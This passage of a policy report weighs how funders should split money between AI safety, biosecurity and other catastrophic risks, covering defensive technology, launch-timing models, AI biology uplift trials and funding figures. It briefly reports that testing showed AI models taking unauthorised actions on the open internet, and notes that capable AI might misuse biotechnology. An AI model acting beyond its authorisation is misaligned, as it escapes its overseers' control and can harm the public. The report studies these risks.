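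Nobody will know the second date in advance, so a funder has to track both the threat and the defences. To test detection, an inspector could add a harmless artificial sequence to a city's sewage without telling the laboratory, and time how long it takes to raise the alarm. A drill could show how many hospital workers receive a well-fitting respirator within a day. To track the threat, the funder could repeat the MIT researchers' test of DNA suppliers, and measure how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. If the threat is advancing faster than defences are being installed, money should go to whatever would slow the threat soonest, such as DNA screening. The defences may already be behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

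### Defensive accelerationism

The best-known popular version of these ideas comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for faster, market-driven technological progress. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology could make the future vastly better, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He thought that companies pursuing profit would not automatically find the right directions.

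Buterin called his alternative "d/acc". The "acc" means acceleration, and in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) explains the "d" as decentralised, democratic and differential defence. Decentralisation is the main difference from Bostrom's approach. Bostrom has considered global surveillance as a defence against easily made weapons, while Buterin looks for defences, such as air filters and secure telephones, that people can use without handing control to a central authority.

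ChainCatcher's summary of Buterin's 2025 essay describes two measures for AI besides accelerating defensive technology: legal liability for its users, deployers and developers, and a "soft pause" built into industrial hardware, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%. The pause would need the kind of worldwide coordination that defensive technology is supposed to make less necessary.

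The idea has attracted money. 80,000 Hours reported that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme for defensive technology. By March 2026 Buterin had committed about $40 million to secure hardware and systems, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. He disagreed with the Future of Life Institute's turn towards political campaigns, which he feared would cause a backlash or lead to authoritarian solutions. The institute had earlier raised about $500 million from cryptocurrency he gave it.

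Buterin is most optimistic about computer security, which he has called "naturally defense-favoring". According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he reasons that an AI system able to prove hard mathematical theorems can also prove that a program is secure. He accepts that someone must first define "secure", and that a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still omit something important. The argument is plausible for new software whose makers are willing to do this work. It applies much less to biology, because nobody can rewrite the human immune system to a specification.

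### Speeding up protective uses of AI

Since 2025, some researchers have proposed speeding up uses of AI that would help people manage the risks from AI and other technologies. These include systems that forecast new dangers, help governments verify compliance with treaties, search for unfamiliar pathogens or carry out alignment research. A funder can bring such uses forward by collecting the data they need, designing tests of how well they work, or paying for computing power. The market would probably produce many of them eventually, so funding might bring them forward by only a few months. But when AI is improving quickly, those months can be enough to get a defence ready before the corresponding attack.

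Governments have begun to pay for some of this work. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Buterin's $40 million goes partly to biodefence as well as computer security.

Many of these tools are dual-use, including software that finds security flaws. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether people could build technologies that work only when used for defence. Some existing technologies come close. Respirators, for example, can't be used to start an epidemic, so a funder can support them with little worry. A flaw-finding tool requires more thought about who gets it and when.

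*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving defenders a head start through "differential access", with three levels: promoting access to an AI capability, managing it, and denying it by default. Vitalik Buterin dislikes choosing among users. In October 2026 he supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had left advanced offensive skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* quotes his view that restricting uses is much less serious than restricting users, which could make people second-class citizens because of their nationality or credentials. He also thought the world needed as much time as possible to check old code before the most powerful attacks arrived.

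Removing a skill from a model is fairer than choosing who may have it, but it also takes the skill away from defenders. Differential access, which gives the skill to chosen defenders, fails if they leak it or are slow to use it. Slow use is a serious problem. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will let attackers find every organisation with a given weakness and attack many at once, while old software and inertia hold back organisations with poor security. It recommends public investment in tools that let outside suppliers repair their customers' systems, so that each hospital or small business does not have to act on its own.

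Researchers also have more incentive to work on attacks than on defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) suggests that specialists tend to see a new attack as a discovery about how a system works, and a new defence as a temporary repair. A funder who pays for "AI security research" in general may therefore get more attacks than defences, and would do better to pay for defences that organisations install.

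### Should superintelligent AI come first?

The hardest ordering question is whether to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans at practically every intellectual task, before or after other dangerous technologies. In 2002 Bostrom favoured building it before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligent AI that worked as intended could help design defences against self-copying nanomachines, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make AI safer. Building the AI first might also mean that people had to survive only one dangerous step instead of two.

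Developing AI before other technologies leaves less time to make it safe. Whether to wait depends on two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, builds up for as long as people remain vulnerable. A transition risk comes from a single step, such as launching the first superintelligent system. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk, but the state risk keeps accumulating.

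*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's estimates to compare how much a year's delay in building superintelligent AI would reduce AI risk with how much risk other dangers would add during that year. Nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar dangers add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. If a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one point, the reduction is about 300 times larger than the added risk. Engineered pandemics and other future technologies add much more, about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, that is still only 0.08 points a year, though a dangerous technology might arrive suddenly. The one-point figure is a guess that assumes superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to remove that risk.

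A more general answer comes from Binder (2021), in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*. Let *x* be the chance that launching the AI causes extinction, *b* the yearly chance of extinction from everything else, and *λ* the rate at which safety research reduces *x*. Waiting a little longer reduces AI risk at a rate of *λx*, but it also loses, at a rate of *b*(1 − *x*), futures in which the AI would have worked. The two are equal when

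*x* = *b* / (*b* + *λ*).

If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by about a tenth each year, people should wait to launch AI until its risk has fallen to about 1%.

The table applies the model to an AI risk that starts at 10%.

| Delay | AI risk at launch | Total risk if other dangers are 0.1% a year | Total risk if other dangers are 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
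| 10 years | 3.7% | 4.6% | 13% |
| 23 years | 1.0% | 3.3% | 21% |
| 50 years | 0.07% | 4.9% | 39% |

If other dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year, the best delay before launching the AI is about 23 years. At 1% a year, it is about one year. Ord's figures imply a risk close to 0.1%, which supports a substantial delay. But the model assumes that a successful AI removes every other danger. Sandberg points out that even a superintelligent system may be unable to remove some risks, and that it could create new ones. If so, launching early has less benefit, and the case for waiting is stronger.

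Binder also shows why a government might launch AI too soon. A government that fears destruction by a rival might put its own yearly risk at 1%, and would then accept a 9% risk from AI. If researchers published a technique that lowered the AI risk from 20% to 5%, this government would launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. In that case, sharing safety research could increase the total danger.

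In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive today and arrives at much shorter delays. He assumes they have about 40 years left on average, and that medicine designed by a superintelligent system could extend this to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. When he allows for safety progress, the best delay is usually a few years or less, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

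Bostrom and Binder reach different conclusions mainly because they count different things as the danger of waiting. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Putting that into Binder's formula in place of the 0.1% chance of extinction raises the acceptable AI risk from 1% to 20%. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis, so it does not show how to minimise existential risk. His model also implies that older people should be more impatient than the young, but not everyone who stands to gain from an early launch wants one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58, described the case for acceleration as abhorrent in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*).

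Bostrom's timing advice is more useful than the 97% figure. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study that system. A pause of months or a few years at that point could therefore help more than an equally long pause earlier. But he warns that a pause could also shift work to less careful developers or secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced abruptly when it ended. People who thought an early pause had been pointless might refuse a later one. Delaying AI therefore needs far more cooperation than installing air filters.

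Slowing every technology together is a poor alternative to choosing among them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that if risk depends on the stage technology has reached, and later stages are safe enough, faster progress lowers the total risk because people spend less time at the dangerous stages. A stage with a risk of 0.2% a year carries a total risk of about 10% if it lasts 50 years, but 5% if it lasts 25. This doesn't settle whether to speed up or slow down AI, because the paper finds that acceleration has no clear effect on risks that come from developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may reduce risk more than changing the speed of everything.

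A funder who cannot delay AI can still make a delay less dangerous. If better defences halved the risk from the other dangers in the table from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the best launch date would move from 23 to 30 years away, and the total risk would fall from 3.3% to 2.0%. Part of that reduction would come from seven more years of AI safety research, because biodefence would make it less risky to wait.

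## Deciding how much of the effort should go to AI

A funder who considers several technologies dangerous still has to decide how much of the budget AI should get. 80,000 Hours used to promote work on a range of global problems, but in April 2025 it chose to put its new effort into AGI. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), its staff wrote that companies could plausibly build AGI within a decade and that people had done fairly little to reduce the risks. Bowerman, of 80,000 Hours, expected about 80% of its podcast episodes to be about AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years. Articles on other problems stayed online, but with less promotion.

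### The case for putting AI first

The case for prioritizing AI starts with the size of the risk. Ord, the superforecasters and the experts in the 2022 tournament gave very different estimates, but they all ranked AI as the most likely cause of the worst outcomes.

AI also attracts far more money than other dangerous technologies. On the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* points out that investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses, and that nobody pays virus engineers salaries in the tens of millions. The page compares AI to an imaginary nuclear fuel that earns more money the further companies enrich it, until at some unknown point it explodes and kills everyone.

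The investment is good evidence that AI will keep advancing quickly, but not that it will kill people. The same page estimates that an American child is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 far lower, at 3%. A funder can reject the page's estimate and still accept that AI leaves less time to prepare than other technologies do.

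AI can also speed up other technologies, including dangerous ones and the defences against them. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a particular protein by 40%. In June 2026 Anthropic described an exercise in which two-person teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, used AI to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The teams took 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the same plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No team did the task without AI to check that estimate, and nobody tested the plans in a field. But even a tenth of that saving would matter to anyone designing a defence or an attack.

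AI may also be speeding up its own development. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos 5.1 model reported no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company could attribute to AI. Ten weeks later, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI that automates AI research. If progress does accelerate, work that has to be finished before the most powerful systems arrive is more urgent than work that can be done later.

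AI probably affects every long-term problem. Some people conclude from this that anyone who worries about disease or hunger should work on AI, but that doesn't follow. Electricity also affects almost every modern problem, and a malaria charity would not save more lives by building power stations. If AI is about to change a problem, that may be a reason to work on AI, or to work faster on the problem itself.

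### Reasons not to concentrate

Other dangers continue while people work on AI. In July 2026, delegates from 88 countries met in Kuala Lumpur to discuss health security during a growing outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, according to the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026). Governments do not reliably replace the money when private funders leave. The Trump administration had cut some biodefence funding and left key federal posts empty, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), summarising New York Times reporting.

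Expertise is also slow to rebuild. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs a biosecurity programme, cites a count of fewer than 200 people worldwide who work full-time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. Suppose 60 of them left because their grants ended, and the field could train 12 replacements a year. Replacing them would take five years, and the new people would have less experience. A foundation that moved its money to AI and then changed its mind could restore the grants in a month, but not the lost staff. This is a reason to keep a minimum level of funding in each serious field, though it doesn't settle how high the minimum should be.

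AI may also look larger than other risks partly because it is a broader category. Computers are an even broader one, since they are involved in every AI catastrophe and in some that have nothing to do with AI, such as a software fault that disables power grids. "Computers" would therefore outrank "AI" on any list of risks. Suppose AI carries a 3% risk and other computer failures add 0.5 percentage points, for a total of 3.5%. Suppose the world spends $300 million a year on AI safety and $10 billion on making other computer systems safe. Dividing risk by spending, as in the earlier example with technologies A, B and C, gives 0.01 percentage points per million dollars for AI and about 0.0003 for computers as a whole. By this measure, a funder who moved from AI to computers because the total risk was larger would be making an investment about 30 times worse.

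Ranking AI above biology does not show that AI projects remove more risk per dollar. AI may still be a good investment, since a broad category can contain excellent projects. But a funder has to compare individual projects, such as a new test for deceptive models and a trial of air filters, rather than whole categories.

The risk from AI is also hard to separate from other risks, because most of the ways AI could cause mass death involve a more concrete disaster, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a failure of food supplies. Some work classed as biology therefore also reduces the risk from AI. How much it does so depends on whether AI helps people make dangerous pathogens. Researchers have studied that question more closely than any other link between two of these technologies.

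### Does AI help people do dangerous biology?

Successful biological attacks are rare, partly because people who want to kill at random seldom have the skills to carry one out. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who fears that AI will give intelligence to malicious people who are otherwise average.

The main sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024), considered two ways AI might increase biological risk. Chatbots might help people find information and plan an attack, and specialised tools trained on biological data might help experts design new agents. The review found four studies of chatbots. The first had a few groups of students use chatbots but had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found that AI gave a statistically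 significant advantage over the internet. Anthropic reported a minor advantage but didn't publish enough detail to judge it.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk, but cautioned against reading this as a dismissal of the danger. They also objected that the studies covered only planning. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and nobody had tested whether better information led to success at those later stages.

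Their conclusion about information is now out of date. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year, it added stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

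A controlled study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, then measured what novices could do with such models. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds outside science, and 47 had scientific training and could program. They worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, some for up to 13 hours, either with several AI models or with the internet alone. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. This comparison is less secure than the one between novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

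The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on one virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices were apparently not using the models' full abilities, which suggests that the gap between novices with AI and models alone could shrink as people learn to use AI or as models need less guidance.

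The results in a real laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by the non-profit Active Site. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction except safety training and a lesson on using AI. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters.

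Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. But the group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

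How much newer models would help novices depends on why the novices in the trial failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot would change little. But SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models can correct that. A planner should therefore not assume that the trial's results, which are for AI from mid-2025, also hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

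Specialists had expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would finish the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. So in their view, even a fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double the risk, because an attack requires much more than laboratory work.

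Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* treats a bioweapon plan as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance, the plan succeeds less than 1% of the time, and making one step certain would only double that. By the same arithmetic, if AI raised the chance at every step from 50% to 60%, the plan would succeed 2.8% of the time (0.6⁷), more than three times as often. So far the evidence supports a large gain in planning and a small or uncertain one in hands-on work, so controls on materials and laboratories remain worth paying for.

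Even for planning, the evidence varies with the test. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared non-experts with and without one of Amazon's unreleased models in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They confirmed a material advantage for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial in which ten novices used the company's new model and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Everyone had AI, so the trial compared two products and did not test whether AI helps more than the internet does.

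Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first, since experts need less of it to become dangerous. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new one. The evidence included a repeat of the crop exercise, in which specialists scored slightly higher than general biologists, but graders could not reliably tell their plans apart.

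Anthropic was assessing its own product, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* urged it to commission independent assessments and expand its tests with human participants. The company has nevertheless accepted limits on its public model's usefulness because of such tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the model passes requests about virology and other dual-use subjects to a weaker one, so biologists cannot yet use the public model for professional research.

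Specialised biological tools have also improved since Peppin and colleagues found them unreliable. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. This weakens the argument that such tools fail outside a computer, although the viruses don't infect people, and experts made and tested them in a proper laboratory.

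### Counting each catastrophe once

If AI can help someone cause a pandemic, a planner has to decide whether to count that pandemic as an AI risk or a biological risk. Many would count it as both. Suppose there are three possible catastrophes and at most one of them happens.

| Catastrophe | Chance | Counted under AI | Counted under biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system harms people without using a pathogen | 3% | 3% | 0 |
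| Pandemic engineered with AI's help | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Pandemic engineered without AI | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Total | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The two headings add up to 6%, although the real risk is 5%. To correct the total, subtract the overlap once:

4% + 2% − 1% = 5%.

AI's share of the corrected total risk depends on where the shared pandemic is counted. The share is 80% if the pandemic is counted under AI and 60% if it is counted under biology, so two foundations could agree on every probability and still report very different shares.

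Double counting can also change which project looks best. Suppose an alignment project would cut the risk in the first row by 5%, and DNA screening would cut the risk in both pandemic rows by 10%. Screening would remove 0.2 percentage points of risk and alignment 0.15. But a planner who applied the 5% to AI's whole 4% would also credit alignment with 0.2 points, even though in this example alignment does nothing to stop a person from misusing an obedient model.

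Planners can avoid both errors by giving each catastrophe one row, including those that need two technologies, and crediting each project with the risk it removes from every row it affects. When two projects affect the same row, the second gets credit only for reducing the risk that the first leaves. If DNA screening and filters on AI models would each halve the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, and they work independently, together they would remove three quarters of the risk rather than all of it.

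The rows can then guide spending. If returns are logarithmic and every row is equally tractable, all the world's safety spending is best split in proportion to risk, with 60% going to the first row and 20% to each of the others. If the first row is only a third as tractable, each row should get a third. Uncertainty about tractability can therefore affect the split as much as the dispute over how dangerous AI is.

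These are shares of everyone's spending, so a single funder should give where the total falls short. If all the rows are equally tractable, and others already spend $600 million on the first row and $100 million on each pandemic row, a foundation with $200 million should split it equally between the pandemic rows and give nothing to the first row, even though the first row accounts for most of the risk.

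### How AI changed a biosecurity programme

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work shows how taking the link between AI and biosecurity seriously can change a funder's priorities. In 2015, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it favoured biosecurity partly because some measures would also help against natural pandemics. In 2026 it invited proposals aimed specifically at engineered threats, and gave AI as a central reason. It said that AI could make it easier for people to develop new biological weapons, and that capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm, a danger that was not part of its case in 2015.

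The staff considered these problems increasingly urgent and wanted to "spend more and spend faster". They expected to give over $100 million during the year. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists viruses engineered with AI tools, alongside mirror bacteria, among what may be the biggest risks to humanity.

The funder's reasons changed more than the kinds of work it sought. A listing of the call, *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, includes clean air and protective equipment, which work the same way no matter who or what designed the virus. It also includes safeguards on AI and biotechnology, which would reduce the risk in the row the two fields share. Concern about AI thus led this funder to spend more on biology, whereas a simple ranking of the two technologies would suggest spending less.

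Governments and companies have also started to fund work on the overlap between AI and biology. A *Hindustan Times* article describes a new British AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and will try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Planners can double-count this money, just as they can double-count a pandemic. If they count all of it as both AI and biosecurity spending, both fields will look less neglected than they are.

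## Assigning the work and deciding who sets the priorities

The risk of a pandemic engineered with AI's help falls under both AI and biology, and each field may leave it to the other. AI testers may assume that biologists are watching the laboratories, while biologists may assume that AI companies are controlling their models. The division of work therefore affects which dangers get any attention. A funder or government can create one body for all the technologies, a separate body for each, or separate bodies with a small team to coordinate them.

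### One body for all the technologies

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and its staff studied AI, biology, nanotechnology and natural disasters side by side. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy had given the institute more than $14 million by December 2021. The institute produced both the 2008 survey of extinction risks and the 2014 brief on four emerging technologies, which a specialist body would have had little reason to produce.

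The institute depended on a single host, though. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. A funder that pays for all its cross-technology research in one place can lose it for reasons unrelated to the research.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has a similar mandate and has outlived its Oxford counterpart. Its researchers developed the scheme for sorting catastrophes by the system that fails, and edited the Beard and Hobson anthology. Both centres mainly produced lists, methods and warnings, and had no power to inspect a laboratory or block the release of an AI model.

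RAND has a narrower version of this arrangement. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes a centre where biologists, AI engineers and policy analysts work together. This suits dangers that require knowledge of both biology and AI to understand, but the centre would have to hire more specialists to cover a third technology.

### A separate body for each

Governments mostly assign the safety of different technologies to separate bodies. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests AI models, while the Health and Safety Executive inspects laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The institute's tests helped reveal that AI models would take unauthorised actions on the open internet. The two jobs need different expertise, so laboratory inspectors could not have found this, and the institute's programmers would be poor judges of a laboratory's air filters.

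Separate bodies can miss risks that fall between their remits. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that assessments of how AI affects biological risk have largely focused on deliberate misuse. AI may also draw hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories into biological work, with no harmful intent but at the edge of the normal safety rules. An AI tester looking for terrorists could overlook them, and a laboratory inspector might not know they exist.

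### Separate bodies with some coordination

Coefficient Giving has separate funds for AI and biosecurity, and a third for work that serves both. The third has made over 250 grants totaling more than $400 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. This fund pays for academic research, career support, and efforts to bring more people into the field, but it does not direct the other two. Coordination comes from the executive who leads grantmaking on both AI safety and biosecurity.

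This arrangement keeps specialists in charge of specialist grants, and it has been fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. It says staff time is now the main limit on its impact.

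The structure works less well for dangers outside the two main fields. A proposal on geoengineering might qualify for a research grant from the third fund, but Coefficient Giving says it focuses primarily on AI and bioengineering. Someone reporting an unfamiliar hazard might find nobody there who could judge it.

A smaller funder recently became much more specialised. The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. In 2026 its operator, EA Funds, replaced it with a fund for transformative AI. The new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI, partly because its staff have limited expertise in those fields. That is a sensible reason to specialise, but small projects on nuclear risk now have one fewer place to apply.

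The amount worth spending on coordination depends on the number of bodies. If every pair has to keep in touch, *n* bodies need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, but with a coordinator they need only *n*. Two bodies have one link, so a shared manager or a regular meeting is probably enough. Six bodies have 15 links, which a coordinator would cut to six. A foundation that spends 3% of its budget on coordination has to achieve about 3% more with the remaining 97% than it otherwise would to justify the expense.

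A government could also assign work by stage of protection instead of by technology. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organises its advice to the US government on AI and biology this way, with chapters on prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Its prevention chapter covers AI models, biological data, DNA orders and laboratories together. A government that put one office in charge of all prevention would be less likely to overlook an AI-assisted hobbyist. But that office would need almost every kind of specialist, since the technologies have least in common at the prevention stage.

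### What governments had done by late 2026

In October 2026 the British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab, one of the clearer steps towards joining AI and biosecurity. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the government, published the announcement as *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the text, adds that the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation and that one of its first tasks will be to detect outbreaks earlier.

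The companies' share of the lab's budget, up to two thirds of the total, is mostly credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, along with model access and technical help, so it can't pay for a laboratory building or a virologist. The lab can still do useful work on vaccines, but because it is funded by companies whose products are part of the problem, it would be a poor choice to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

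The same package included another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £65 million for biological surveillance and medicines, and £130 million for cyber-defence, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Including the government's £100 million for the lab, biology got £165 million in new public money, more than AI testing did. This coordination covers AI's overlap with biology and computer security, but not geoengineering or nanotechnology.

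American law has required officials to assess several catastrophic risks together since 2022, but assessing risks does not determine who acts on a warning. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. A trigger would also help divide the work. For example, if an AI model passed an agreed test of skill in handling viruses, the rule could require the AI testers to notify the health ministry that day.

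The United Nations' 2024 Pact for the Future mentions existential risks and calls for global governance of long-term risks. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this was still at the planning stage.

### How much each field receives

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list compiled in mid-2026.

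| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Biosecurity's share of the two | 15% | 16% | About 13% |

Biosecurity's share has stayed fairly steady while its budget has grown fivefold. At this funder, at least, the growth in AI spending has not taken money away from biosecurity. The figures do not show whether 13% to 16% is the right share, and the top row may leave out some of the organisation's work on AI policy.

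Other AI safety funders are growing too. The adviser Longview Philanthropy had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025, and $266 million by June 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give about $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including AI safety and biosecurity. Adding such figures together would overstate the total, because some funders give through one another.

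Estimates of biosecurity spending depend on what is counted. In early 2024, *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* put philanthropic spending at roughly $1 billion a year, led by the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, and American government spending at $24.3 billion in 2023. But it estimated that funders in the effective altruism movement, who supply most of the philanthropic money aimed specifically at catastrophic biological risks, gave only about $40 million of the $1 billion, or 4%. Biosecurity therefore received far more than AI safety if all this spending is counted, but much less if only philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risks is.

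These figures are rough. The estimate took no more than 40 hours to prepare, and an early version treated a five-year budget request as one year's spending. A reader noticed the error, which had made the American share of government spending look like 90% instead of about 25%. A funder deciding whether biosecurity is neglected should ask what the $1 billion buys, since work on ordinary flu vaccines helps against only some engineered viruses.

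### What the research literature covers

Counting publications is another way to see where effort goes. Jehn and colleagues searched a large open database in July 2024 for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by the works they cite. Two documents count as similar if they share many references, but a shared reference counts for less if many other documents also cite it. For example, if 100 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, sharing it adds 1/100 to the link between two documents, while sharing a specialised article that only four documents cite adds 1/4.

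About half of the documents had too little in common with the rest to be grouped. After removing irrelevant groups, such as one about risks to individual patients, the team reviewed 1,105 documents in ten clusters. These cover the field's foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits), resilience and food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies. Neither nuclear war nor nanotechnology has its own cluster.

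The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or roughly 23% a year. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the total. Around three quarters of authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. Many of those ten work at a few institutions, including the Cambridge centre and formerly the Oxford one.

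The study is good evidence about who uses the vocabulary of global catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about who works on the dangers. Physicists and climate scientists had studied nuclear war for decades before the vocabulary existed, and most still do not use it. A funder would be wrong to conclude from the missing cluster that nobody studies nuclear war. The study also undercounts AI safety research, because researchers publish much of it on online forums that the database does not cover. Counting papers also cannot show whether a topic deserves more of them.

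Jehn and colleagues have a stake in the field they describe. Jehn works at one of the leading institutions in the study, Open Philanthropy paid for the research, and one co-author, Luke Kemp, had already criticised the field's lack of diversity. Anyone can check the counts, because the team published its data and code. The recommendations, such as more research on subjects other than AI, depend more on the team's judgement.

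### The democratic criticism

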